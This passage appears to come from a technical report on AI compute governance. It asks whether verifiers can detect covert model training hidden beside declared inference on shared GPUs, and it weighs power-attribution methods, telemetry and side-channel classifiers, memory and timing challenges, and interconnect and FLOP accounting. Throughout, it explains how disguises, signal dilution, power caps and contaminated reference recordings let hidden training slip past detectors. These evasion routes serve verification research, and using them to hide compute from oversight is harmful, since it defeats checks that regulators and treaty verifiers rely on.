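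Training and token generation also rely on different parts of the chip, mainly the tensor cores and the memory, respectively. Their combined power draw may therefore also differ from the sum of what each draws alone, but nobody appears to have tested that pair. If it does differ, a verifier can't determine exactly how much power a serving job contributes on a shared chip by measuring that job alone.

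### Predicting each share and scaling it

Since no simple rule worked, Vamja and colleagues trained statistical models to predict power from DCGM's counters, using linear regression and three methods that combine many decision trees (gradient boosting, random forest and XGBoost). The models did well on workloads similar to their training data. For example, models trained on inference with Granite, IBM's language model, predicted Llama's power use well. Errors were largest when the researchers trained on Llama and tested on matrix multiplication. In such mismatched tests, linear regression was often off by more than 90%.

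Training on all the workloads together gave the lowest errors, and random forest was the most reliable method. Adding detailed readings from Nsight Compute improved predictions for matrix multiplication, but collecting those readings slows programs too much for normal operation. A verifier would have trouble assembling complete training data, because an undeclared job may be unlike any declared workload.

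To estimate the power of a partition, the researchers first convert its counters to whole-chip units. The model then predicts what the chip would draw if only that partition's job were running, and they subtract the idle power. Finally, they scale the predictions so that they add up to the measured active power:

Sᵢ = P × Eᵢ / (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ)

Here P is the chip's measured active power, Eᵢ is the predicted active power of partition i and Sᵢ is its scaled share.

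The scaling step makes a large correction. In one test, Granite ran on a two-slice partition and Llama on a three-slice partition. The sum of the two predictions was above the measured power, with an average error of about 40%. The sum was about 70 W too high even while both partitions were idle.

Suppose a chip's measured active power is 200 W and the model predicts 150 W for job 1 and 130 W for job 2. The predictions add up to 280 W, which is 40% too high. Scaling them to add up to 200 W gives about 107 W and 93 W. If job 1 has two slices and job 2 has three, their shares of the chip's 85 W idle power are 34 W and 51 W. Adding these gives 141 W and 144 W, which matches the chip's total reading of 285 W.

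The total is now exact, but the split depends on an assumption that both predictions were too high by the same percentage. Other assumptions fit the same reading:

| Assumption | Job 1, active power | Job 2, active power |
|---|---|---|
| Both predictions are too high by the same percentage | 107 W | 93 W |
| Only the prediction for job 2 is wrong | 150 W | 50 W |
| Only the prediction for job 1 is wrong | 70 W | 130 W |

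A verifier can't tell which row is right because the chip has no separate power sensor for each partition. Vamja and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true values to check their power shares against.

They checked indirectly instead, by keeping one job steady, changing the load in the other partition and watching whether the steady job's estimated share of the power changed. It did with models trained on whole-GPU data. They then fitted a new model while the jobs were running, with each partition's counters as separate inputs and the whole chip's power as the target. To predict one partition's power, they set the other partitions' counters to zero.

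With these models, the steady job's average share no longer shifted visibly when its neighbour started, and the predictions were closer to the measured total before scaling. Results were similar when three language models ran on partitions of three, two and one slices. Fitting a model to about 7,400 samples took less than two seconds, but the researchers say the method can't run in real time and suggest using it for reports made afterwards.

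A method that always gives a job the same share of the power reading can still be wrong. If two jobs running together don't draw the sum of what each draws alone, a job's real contribution may change when its neighbour starts, and a constant share wouldn't reflect that change.

Scaling can also hide an undeclared job. Suppose a third job that isn't on the operator's list adds 50 W of active power to the chip in the example. The measured figure rises to 250 W, which is still below the 280 W the model predicts for the two listed jobs, so all the power seems accounted for. Scaling then assigns 134 W and 116 W to the listed jobs, which includes the hidden job's power. A verifier would do better to examine the gap between predicted and measured power before scaling. But if that gap can reach 40% with no hidden job, a small training job won't stand out.

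### Attribution research since the IBM study

More recent methods predict power better, though not yet for this purpose. *Wattchmen* (Tran, Maiterth and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy each GPU instruction uses by running many small test programs and solving the resulting system of equations. For the V100, it used 90 programs to cover 90 instructions. The average error over a range of real workloads was 11% on the A100 and 12% on the H100. On a chip drawing 600 W, a 12% error is 72 W. To apply the method, a verifier would also need a profile of the instructions each job executes, which an operator hiding a job wouldn't supply.

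Other researchers have tried to define what a fair division would be. They use the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that gives each participant the average of what it adds to the total, taken over every order in which the participants could join. For two jobs, the share of job 1 is

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) + v(1,2) − v(2)]

where v(1) and v(2) are the active power of each job alone and v(1,2) is their active power together. Suppose the 150 W and 130 W in the earlier example were exact measurements of the jobs running alone. Job 1 adds 150 W if it starts first and 70 W if it starts second, so its Shapley share is 110 W. Job 2's share is 90 W. Scaling gave 107 W and 93 W, so the two methods nearly agree here.

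Two jobs require only three measurements, one of each job alone and one of both together. The number grows very quickly as more jobs share the chip. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) puts the number at 255 runs for eight requests to a language model and about 4.3 billion for 32. A verifier has a more basic problem, because the method requires running the hidden job by itself and the verifier doesn't know that job exists.

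Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, measured every combination for groups of eight requests on a language-model server, mostly using an A800, a version of the A100 made for China. Compared with the Shapley shares, dividing energy in proportion to token counts assigned between a fifth and a quarter of it to the wrong requests. Dividing it in proportion to what each request used when run alone misassigned 8 to 10%.

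If every prediction were perfect, IBM's scaling would amount to that second rule, so better predictions alone may not produce the Shapley shares. However, the requests in Luo and colleagues' tests shared batches within one program, and two separate jobs might interact less. Their model, which uses only token counts, reduced the misplaced energy to 6 to 9%, but training it required shares measured from the true combinations.

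### Why an accusation needs more than a carbon report

For carbon accounting, the total matters most. Scaling makes the shares add up to the energy the chip used, so the operator doesn't leave any out or count any twice. A mistake in the split has little effect. A share that was 13 W too high for a whole year would charge the tenant for about 114 extra kilowatt-hours. Some errors will also cancel out across many jobs and chips, and the operator doesn't need to calculate the shares quickly.

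An accusation of hidden training concerns one job during one period, so errors in other jobs' estimates can't offset an error in that job's estimate. Suppose a verifier treats active power above 120 W as a sign of training in job 1's partition. The verifier would clear the job based on the scaled estimate of 107 W, but the same reading is consistent with 150 W. Verifiers could also wrongly suspect honest jobs, which would be common in a large data center. If attribution errors pushed 2% of honest jobs over the threshold, a verifier checking 10,000 of them would wrongly suspect 200.

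The verifier would also need to know how large the error could be. In *The Energy Blind Spot*, Panigrahy and Tyagi (2026) consider the processor cores in NVIDIA's GB10 desktop systems, which have no supported energy reading of their own. They argue that nobody can limit the error of a software estimate without real measurements to calibrate it against. MIG partitions have the same weakness.

Another reason not to rely on estimated shares is that they come from the activity counters, so converting the counters into watts adds little to what the verifier could already see in them. The new information is the chip's total power, the one figure that scaling takes as given.

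### How a shared power cap links the jobs

MIG doesn't isolate power, so jobs in separate instances slow each other when their combined draw reaches the chip's power cap. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect on an H100 with a 700 W cap. A small program training GPT-2 drew 500 to 650 W when it had the whole chip. Seven copies running in seven MIG instances repeatedly reached the cap, and each time the chip lowered its clock speed. Every instance ran the same job, so the experiment didn't test training beside serving.

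A memory-bound quantum-computing simulation behaved differently. It ran at the power cap when it had the whole chip, and the clock fell from 1,980 to 1,815 MHz. Seven copies running in separate instances together peaked at 670 W, because each instance's limited memory bandwidth held down its power draw. A serving partition that mostly generates tokens may behave similarly, which would leave more of the power limit for training in a neighboring partition.

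Once a chip reaches its power cap, the power reading stops being useful for detecting another job. Suppose a chip with a 700 W cap draws 450 W while serving, and training would add another 300 W. The reading rises by only 250 W, and the chip slows down. If the declared work already keeps the chip at its cap, additional training may not change the reading at all.

The clock speed and the speed of the jobs would still change, but a lower clock is weak evidence by itself. When *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) ran one large matrix multiplication repeatedly on an H100, power and temperature control moved the clock between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz with no second job present.

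The slowdown may also fall mostly on the hidden job. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, changing the power cap from 200 to 700 W did not change the memory's clock speed. Token generation depends mainly on memory, so reaching the cap should slow it less than it slows the matrix multiplications in training. Users of the declared service might not notice much.

Operators can also have honest reasons for choosing a low power cap. Espenshade, Peng and colleagues tested partitioned A100s with caps of 250, 200 and 150 W in *Characterizing Training Performance and Energy for Foundation Models and Image Classifiers*, running identical training jobs in every partition. The largest gains came from fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with small batches. Compared with using the whole GPU at full power, partitioning it under a 150 W cap increased total training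 speed by 55% and cut energy use per example by 42%. An operator who wants to save energy on fine-tuning may therefore choose the conditions in which power readings reveal least.

### How often the power sensor samples

Even the total power reading has gaps. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs with a program that switched the GPU's power draw between high and low at chosen intervals. They compared nvidia-smi's readings with this known pattern and, where they had physical access to the GPU, with an external meter.

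On the A100, the power reading updates every 100 ms but averages only the last 25 ms, so it leaves out the other 75 ms. The H100's "instant" reading works the same way, while its default reading is a one-second average. On the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with a CPU, the GPU reading covers only 20 ms of every 100 ms, and the "instant" reading includes the CPU's power. The study doesn't cover Blackwell chips, and there appears to be no similar test of them.

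If power is measured for 25 ms out of every 100 ms, the measurement would completely miss a 19 ms optimizer update 56% of the time and cover all of it only 6% of the time. With time-slicing, each reading would average the power used over about 11 turns.

Regular workloads cause another problem. If a training step takes exactly 100 ms, every reading covers the same part of it, and the power looks steady however much it varies within the step. When Yang, Adámek and Armour ran a 100 ms pattern on an A100, the standard deviation of the error in measured energy reached 30%. Adding short delays, so that the readings covered different parts of the pattern, reduced it to below 5%. A verifier normally can't add delays to an operator's jobs, but would get some of the same benefit from a long recording if the steps didn't line up with the sensor's readings.

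NVIDIA documented the power sensor as accurate to within 5 W, but the researchers found errors of around 5%, or 35 W at 700 W. On any one GPU, the error was almost exactly proportional to the power, so comparisons over time on the same chip are fairly reliable, more so than comparisons between chips.

Other ways of reading power avoid some of these problems. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses NVML's running total of energy, because the one-second power average blurs short phases of serving. Schieffer and colleagues retrieved stored power samples from NVML at 20 ms intervals. *Kareus* (2026), a system for saving energy in training, repeats each piece of work for five seconds to get a stable measurement, then lets the chip cool for five seconds because temperature affects power. On a shared chip, heat from one job could therefore change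 the power another job draws.

AMD's chips allow faster readings. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) sampled the energy counters of the MI250X and MI300A at millisecond intervals. Such frequent sampling could help separate consecutive phases, but not simultaneous jobs.

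## How well training is recognized, and what mixing changes

If training leaves a recognizable pattern in a chip's overall readings, a verifier may be able to detect it without working out how much power each job drew. Three groups of researchers tested such detectors in 2026. One used the chip's own telemetry, one put a probe on its power cables, and one simulated the power draw of a whole facility. Most of their detection rates were high, but none of the groups ran training and serving in separate MIG partitions or under MPS. Applying their results to chips shared in these ways therefore requires further argument, and parts of that argument are weak.

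### Nine readings taken once a second

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used only basic NVML readings, recorded once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds and PCIe traffic in each direction. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 with attempts to disguise the training as something else. Another 352 runs served models, and 185 did other work, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

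The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as average power, the change in memory use and any regular rhythm in the power draw. A random forest then classified each window as AI training or not. On runs it had not been trained on, it classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the AI training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

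The classifier handled new hardware well, with at least 99.4% accuracy on undisguised work when the researchers tested it on a GPU model they had left out of its training data.

The classifier missed more training when the disguise was new to it. In the test that produced the 98.2% figure, it had usually seen other runs of the same disguise, so the researchers also sorted the disguises into 20 families and tested it on each family after leaving that family out of its training data. Mean detection was 95.2% over the 18 families that did not use knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% over all 20. Detection rates for the two families that used that knowledge were 43% and 87%. The classifier also caught only 59% of one of the other 18 families, which manipulated utilization.

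The means give every family equal weight. Four of the 18 ordinary families spread training over several GPUs, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% there. Without those four, the mean falls to 93.8%, which is the better figure for a partitioned chip because MIG cuts off the usual links between GPUs.

A classifier that had trained on examples of a family caught every run of it, but one trained only on undisguised work missed one family completely. This matters for shared chips because a classifier trained only on jobs running alone has had no examples of two jobs mixed together.

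### A probe on the power cables

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200. The probe responds to changes in current, not to its steady level. Each recording lasted five seconds, at about 10 million samples a second. They made 930 recordings of undisguised work, using 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. They recorded each language model running without training and training in three ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and full training that updates the weights only after several batches.

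The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work, and was right 97% of the time on language models it had not seen. The most distinctive sign of training was the optimizer update, which is memory-bound and so makes the current briefly quieter. Nearly all the useful information lay below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256. A verifier could therefore use a much cheaper instrument, though it would still have to sample tens of thousands of times a second.

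The researchers then recorded training under four disguises. In held-out tests, the classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of them. The fourth was a form of training interleaved with inference, and the classifier detected 48% to 88% of it (a 95% interval that reflects differences between the language models). Adding a rule that detects the brief drop in current during a single optimizer update raised this to 98–100%.

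The rule deserves some caution because the researchers wrote it after seeing which disguise their classifier missed. They also chose its threshold to avoid any false alarms on their undisguised recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule added false alarms.

(Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2% as the earlier classifier's mean accuracy on held-out disguises. In Rahman and Tajdari's own paper, 98.2% is the overall accuracy and the held-out mean for all 20 families is 92.2%.)

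For inference, the models in these recordings processed batches of 512-token texts in a continuous loop. This work closely resembles the forward pass of training, which made the test hard in one way. But it left out the main features of a serving job, which are token generation and the irregular arrival of users' requests.

### The rhythm of a whole facility

A verifier might detect a large training run from outside the building because its power use rises and falls about once a second. All the chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange gradients. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the facility's power supply could detect this pattern. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the readings using a published model in which power drops by about 30% during each exchange.

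The rhythm of a training run's power draw drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip. The detector therefore divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second stretches and searches for a frequency that stands out throughout and changes only slowly. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%. The H100's default power reading is a one-second average, so a verifier who relied on it would lose most of this signal.

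The researchers also simulated eight ways to disguise training. The strongest hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings. But when the detector repeated its tests over a full day, it caught 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small training experiment, the same disguise required 93% more compute to produce an equally good model.

These results provide little evidence about whether the detector would catch a small training job hidden beside serving. In the simulation, the main job takes 90% of the peak power, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs share the remaining 10%. Those small jobs appear in both the innocent and the guilty facility, so the detector's threshold is set to tolerate them. In one series of tests, the detector still caught every run when the main job's share fell as low as 20%, but the power it gave up went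 to other training jobs rather than to serving.

### What has to be true on a shared chip

These detectors work on a shared chip only if training leaves a signature in a single chip's readings and that signature remains visible when another job adds its own signal. The operator's permitted work must not produce the same signature, and false alarms must be rare enough for the verifier to investigate them.

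### The signature on a single chip

Both studies on real hardware support the claim that training leaves a signature when it has a chip to itself. But the power rhythm that a facility meter would be used to detect is much weaker on a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues report that the training cycle on a fully loaded A100 moved its 370 W draw by only a few watts (about 0.4%). A job on one chip never stops to exchange gradients, so its power draw doesn't show the 30% drop. A detector for single-chip training has to rely on other signs, such as the optimizer update and changes in memory use.

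The weight update is a weaker sign of training in LoRA, which changes far fewer weights. It was still enough when nothing else was running. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier recognized nearly all undisguised training, and LoRA made up a third of the undisguised training recordings.

These detectors recognize the computation of a training step, whether or not the step changes the model. Kimpson ran a program that performed ordinary training steps but discarded every update, and his detector flagged the entire run. An alarm is therefore evidence that training steps ran, but not proof that they produced a new model.

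### Adding a neighbor's signal

Several tests have mixed training with other work. The table shows how, and how much of the training the researchers detected.

| Test | How the work was mixed | Training detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training interleaved with other work on one chip, held-out disguises | 100% for one family, 87% for another |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training interleaved with inference on one chip, held-out disguises | At least 99% for most forms, 48–88% for the hardest |
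| Kimpson | Separate training and serving processes, time-sliced on one chip | 100% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power, with unrelated work as half the load | 100% |
| No known test | MPS or separate MIG partitions | Unknown |

In all three hardware tests, the chip alternated between training and other work, so the two signals did not overlap as they can under MPS or MIG.

A detector fitted to recordings of jobs running alone can miss training that alternates evenly with serving. Kimpson trained a small model of 168 million parameters beside a serving process, aiming to give training 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. He tested two classifiers built with Gargiulo and Kulp's method from their published recordings. The one fitted to undisguised recordings detected every window of training in the 25% and 75% runs, but none in the 50% run. Neither process paused to keep to its target share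 in the 50% run, so that run was probably the closest of the three to ordinary sharing.

The other classifier, which had also learned from disguised training, caught all three runs. But it flagged every window of declared prompt processing as training, so it would be useless for monitoring most serving chips.

Kimpson's own detector did catch all the hidden training. He fitted it only to recordings of the declared work (token generation, prompt processing and idle time), and it flagged anything that looked different. In the 50% run, the lowest score was 0.658, just above the alarm threshold of 0.629. He did only one run at each share. He tested no share below 25%, so the results don't show whether the detector would catch training that had only a seventh of the chip.

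#### How much weaker the signal becomes

If a training job with the full 30% power swing is confined to a partition that draws a seventh of the chip's power, the chip's total power swings by roughly 30%/7, or about 4%. That is about 26 W on a chip drawing 600 W. Assuming the full 30% is generous, because that swing comes from exchanging gradients with other chips. With the 0.4% swing of a job on a single A100, the change would be about 0.3 W.

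A verifier can make up for a weak signal by watching for longer. For a steady periodic signal, the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR ∝ a √(T/N)

where a is the signal's amplitude, T is the observation time and N is the strength of the noise at nearby frequencies. If the amplitude falls to a seventh and the noise stays the same, T has to be 7² = 49 times as long. A signal that would take five minutes to detect at full strength would then take about four hours.

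That figure assumes a perfectly regular rhythm. Training steps beside a busy server probably won't be regular, because jobs sharing a chip slow each other down by varying amounts. If the rhythm drifts, a detector has to analyze short stretches separately and combine the results. For a signal well below the noise, the required observation time then grows with the fourth power of the reduction in amplitude. Here that is 7⁴ = 2,401 times as long, which turns five minutes into more than eight days, and a fine-tuning job could finish long before then.

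Mixing can also hide the optimizer update. Gargiulo and Kulp's added rule compares the quietest 20 ms of a recording with its typical level. For their hardest disguise, the median drop was 68%, and the threshold in the held-out test was a 32% drop. If the training job's typical level is 1, a 68% drop leaves 0.32 during the update. Now suppose that a serving job in another partition adds steady current fluctuations with a level of 1. The squares of unrelated fluctuations add, so the typical level becomes √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, and the level during the update becomes √(0.32² + 1²) = 1.05. The drop is then only 26%, which is below the threshold, so the rule misses the update. A real serving job would also have quiet moments, which could set off the rule when no one is training.

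#### Energy and per-partition readings

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy use to remain useful evidence even against clever disguises, but on a shared chip the verifier would also need a trustworthy count of the tokens served. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, in the worst case for an A100, total power draw alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. With the tightest extra restrictions, which include re-running the declared work, the limit on hidden work fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

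MIG also removes the readings for GPU utilization and memory utilization, two of the nine that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs. At least 31 of its 166 features depend directly on those two readings, so the classifier could not run on a partitioned chip without changes.

DCGM's separate readings for each partition could more than make up for that loss, because the dilution calculated above applies only to power. Someone could train a classifier on those readings. Rahman and Tajdari suggest tensor activity as an additional signal but did not test it.

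#### What hiding costs

Disguising training usually slows it down. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28% to 69% on the models they timed, compared with undisguised full fine-tuning. Part of that slowdown comes from running inference that nobody needs. On a shared chip, the inference serves real users and earns money, so the operator loses much less by mixing the two. A verifier should therefore not count on the measured slowdowns to deter an operator who already has customers to serve.

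### Permitted work that looks like training

A detector that works perfectly on mixed signals can still wrongly flag a chip that is only serving, if serving produces the same pattern as training. Prompt processing is the most likely cause of this error. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and calculated how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. In 101 of them, or 35%, the ratio fell within the range they had found for training. They concluded that a detector has to look at how readings change over time.

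A load that rises and falls like training can also be mistaken for it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, none of which trained a model, and their detection rules flagged each one in at least 97% of recordings. Every rule flagged one of the five, a service whose requests arrived in regular waves, in every recording. The researchers note that batch work, such as evaluating a model on a large set of questions, may have a similar cycle. They also found that a real A100's power management added its own cycle of two to three seconds whenever the load varied.

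No study has tested these detectors on a busy public service. Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once as a gap in their data, and Kimpson's serving process ran a single small model. A commercial chip may switch between several models and adapters while its traffic rises and falls, so a detector would have to learn far more patterns of ordinary serving.

The rule that the verifier enforces may also permit some training. If operators are allowed to fine-tune small models but not train large ones, a compliant chip that is fine-tuning will still show the signature of training, so detecting the signature does not prove a violation. A detector can also miss chips used for reinforcement learning, because a chip that only generates rollouts contributes to training without showing the signature.

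Kimpson's method doesn't require knowing what training looks like, but it depends more on the operator's declaration. His detector compares the chip's activity with recordings of everything the operator has declared. When he left prompt processing out of the recordings, the detector flagged all prompt processing. The recordings also have to cover several days. In a separate check with short recordings from a single run, an average of 29% of the token generation on other days looked foreign.

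Training that runs while the verifier is making the reference recordings is a more dangerous source of error. In Kimpson's tests, a small share of training in the recordings that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss the 50% run. The detector raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no warning that anything was wrong. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and regularly test the detector with known training. That test training has to resemble the mixtures the verifier is worried about, because the detector that missed the 50% run still caught more than 99% of training that ran alone.

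### The cost of false alarms

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flags 3.06% of windows that contain no training, which would produce many false flags because a monitor checks so many windows. A chip running no training goes through 2,880 windows of 30 seconds in a day, so it would be falsely flagged about 88 times. A data center with 10,000 such chips would get around 880,000 false flags a day.

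Most flags would also be wrong if hidden training were rare. If 100 of 100,000 windows contained training, the classifier would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,057 others, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. The false-positive rate on a real service could be higher or lower than the 3.06% used here, which was measured on workloads the researchers selected.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training. This tradeoff is worse on a shared chip because the signal from a neighboring workload brings the score of hidden training closer to the scores of workloads that involve no training, so a smaller increase in the threshold is enough to miss it.

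A verifier can instead wait for several flags before acting. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when it flags three of five consecutive windows. It raised one alarm in 8.35 hours of idle time and none in 0.475 hours of token generation. Half an hour is too short to establish a low rate, so his 95% upper limit for token generation is 6.3 alarms an hour, which would be 63,000 an hour across 10,000 busy chips. The actual number could be far smaller, and a longer recording of declared serving would be an easy way to find out.

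Kimpson and colleagues combined evidence over each day and got 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of innocent work. If a verifier achieved their target rate of 0.1% per day on individual chips, 10,000 chips would produce about ten false alarms a day, which a team of inspectors might be able to handle.

Longer observation only helps with errors that come and go. If a service that does no training has a steady rhythm like that of training, more observation raises the detector's confidence in the wrong answer. The verifier then needs some other way to learn what the chip is doing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions for the operator but does not by itself establish a violation.

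## Checks that do not depend on splitting the power reading

A hidden training job takes up memory, may exchange data with other chips, and does arithmetic that the declared work doesn't explain. A verifier can check each of these without working out how much power each job drew. These checks all need trustworthy readings or records, so the verifier may also want protected instruments or rules that limit how operators share chips.

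### Memory

Full training needs far more memory than serving, so if an operator declares the size of its model and cache, a verifier can ask about any memory in use beyond the declared amount. But many serving programs reserve most of a chip's free memory for the cache in advance, so the total in use may look the same whatever that memory holds.

A verifier can instead try to fill the GPU's memory. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested this for a verifier who trusts neither the host nor the GPU. They stored 60 GB of random data on an H100. A challenger sent new random numbers at random intervals of up to two minutes, and the GPU had to hash them together with the stored data. A correct answer showed that the GPU could still read the data. If the answer was also fast, it showed that the data was still in the GPU's own memory,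 because answers took over 350 ms longer when the data was in the host's memory.

The researchers then ran language models beside the test. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, pushed some of the random data out to the host, which clearly delayed the answers. The researchers tested serving but not training, and did not calculate error rates.

With 60 GB occupied, an H100 has about 20 GB left. Serving a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB for the weights alone. Even if the server kept no cache, the remaining 4 GB could hold full training of at most 250 million parameters, at 16 bytes each. But LoRA can share the server's weights and needs little extra memory, so a small LoRA job could probably still fit. The test also takes memory that an honest operator could use for the server's cache, so it is most practical on chips that the operator has declared idle.

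Monfared and colleagues also timed puzzles that occupy the GPU's compute units. On the H100, a puzzle based on large matrix multiplications took longer when it ran alongside larger language models. A slow answer therefore shows that the chip is busy, but declared serving also slows the puzzle. A puzzle running in one MIG instance would probably reveal little about a job in another.

*SAGE* (2022) describes a stricter test, a checksum program that occupies every SM so that nothing else can run. Tampering should produce a wrong checksum or a noticeable delay. But the operator has to stop serving during the test, and a hidden job could restart afterwards.

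### Traffic between chips

Ordinary training across several chips has to combine gradients at every step, but serving a large model also produces traffic between chips. The 16-bit weights of a model with 70 billion parameters fill 140 GB and have to be split across chips. Suppose the model has 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and eight H100s share every layer. The chips typically combine partial results twice per layer, so each chip sends about 4.6 MB per token, or about 14 GB per second at 3,000 tokens per second.

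The table gives rough calculations of the traffic that three kinds of hidden training would add.

| Hidden job | Extra data sent by each chip |
|---|---|
| Training that fits on one chip | None |
| Full training of a 1-billion-parameter model, with a copy on each chip and one step per second | 3.5 GB per second |
| LoRA on the split 70-billion-parameter model, at 20% of the chips' peak speed | About 52 GB per second |

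The LoRA job sends the most traffic because every training token passes through the split layers in both directions. It would stand out if the verifier knew how many tokens the server had processed. The 1-billion-parameter job adds only a quarter to the serving traffic, so it could be mistaken for a busier period.

Rahman and Tajdari found training easier to detect on several GPUs than on one, and they attribute this partly to NVLink traffic. But their nine readings include PCIe traffic and not NVLink traffic, so their classifier can only have detected NVLink traffic through indirect effects, such as changes in power.

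A verifier who distrusts the chip's own traffic counters could tap the links. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects this to be very difficult for NVLink, which is proprietary and carries data extremely fast. Links between servers are easier to tap, but at 100 GB per second, saving everything would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so the tap would have to take samples or analyze the data as it passed.

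Traffic between servers is better evidence of training when each server holds a complete model. Serving then sends little more than text between servers, and the text of 3,000 tokens is only about 12 KB, while training across servers can exchange gigabytes at every step. This check would also cover training spread over MIG partitions on different chips. The main complication is that some operators process prompts on one server and generate answers on another, which requires sending the key-value cache between them. For a large model with a compact cache of 0.3 MB per token, 3,000 prompt tokens per second would produce about 1 GB per second of traffic. The operator would have to declare that arrangement.

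*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on every link between a data center and the outside world. The tap would keep only hashes (short fingerprints) of the traffic, which protects users' privacy. The proposal assumes that an operator can't hide much information in the traffic. Its stated aim is to stop the results of covert work from leaving the data center, not to prevent the work. It would not stop an operator from training a model and then serving it from the same chip.

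### Accounting for declared work

At 2 FLOP per parameter, serving the 70-billion-parameter model at 3,000 tokens per second takes about 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is some 5% of the eight H100s' combined peak. A training job running at 20% of peak would add 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP per second, nearly four times the declared work. (Full training of this model wouldn't fit in the chips' 640 GB of memory, so the job would have to use LoRA or train a smaller model.)

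A verifier who knew both the total amount of arithmetic and the true number of tokens would almost certainly detect this job. Without the token count, the same total could come from serving alone, at about 14,400 tokens per second.

A verifier would also need the count to use Rahman and Tajdari's claim that training takes three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. Even with the count, the factor of three may be wrong, because it comes from the amount of arithmetic, and energy use isn't always proportional to that.

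Suppose the eight chips draw 4,800 W in total, whether they are serving 3,000 tokens per second or doing only LoRA training at 20% of peak. Serving then uses 1.6 joules per token, while the LoRA job trains on about 5,700 tokens per second at 0.84 joules each. Full training, on enough chips to hold it, would use about 1.3 joules per token at the same efficiency. Token generation can use more energy per token than training because the chip draws power while its tensor cores wait for data. The factor of three should be more accurate for comparing training with prompt processing.

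#### Counting chip-hours

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several ways to compare declared work with total computing. The simplest uses chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

In one hour, the eight H100s provide eight chip-hours. The declared work accounts for only 2.1 of them if the verifier assumes that efficient serving reaches 20% of peak, but for all eight if the verifier assumes 5%. Either assumption could be reasonable, because utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90% across workloads, and an honest operator may accept low utilization to give users fast answers.

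This method works poorly on shared chips even if the assumed utilization is right. Under MPS, a training job can use tensor cores that would otherwise be idle during token generation, so it may need no extra chip-hours, and the operator could account for every hour while training continued.

#### Counting operations from power

A verifier can instead use power to estimate the total number of operations. In their study of covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues derive the largest amount of hidden work that a power meter can't rule out, as a fraction of the chip's capacity. With average power in place of total energy, their formula is

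β = min [ h(r_high − r_low)/r_hidden + ΔP/(r_hidden F), (1 − h)γ ]

Here h is the fraction of capacity the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy one declared operation might take. r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could take. ΔP is the uncertainty in the chip's overhead power, F is the chip's peak speed, and γ is its peak speed in the hidden work's number format divided by its peak speed in the declared work's format. The first expression is the limit set by energy, and the second is the limit set by spare capacity.

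For 16-bit work on an A100, the researchers measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per declared operation and at least 0.76 per hidden operation. The overhead power was uncertain by 41 W. If declared work uses 5% of capacity, the formula gives β = 0.25. A power meter therefore couldn't rule out hidden training at 20% of capacity, which is four times as much arithmetic as the declared work.

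Re-running the declared work on the verifier's own hardware would lower β only to about 0.18, because most of the uncertainty comes from the overhead power. This figure assumes that energy per operation is nearly the same on both machines. The verifier would also need to know the operator's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for fixing or checking it is ready to use.

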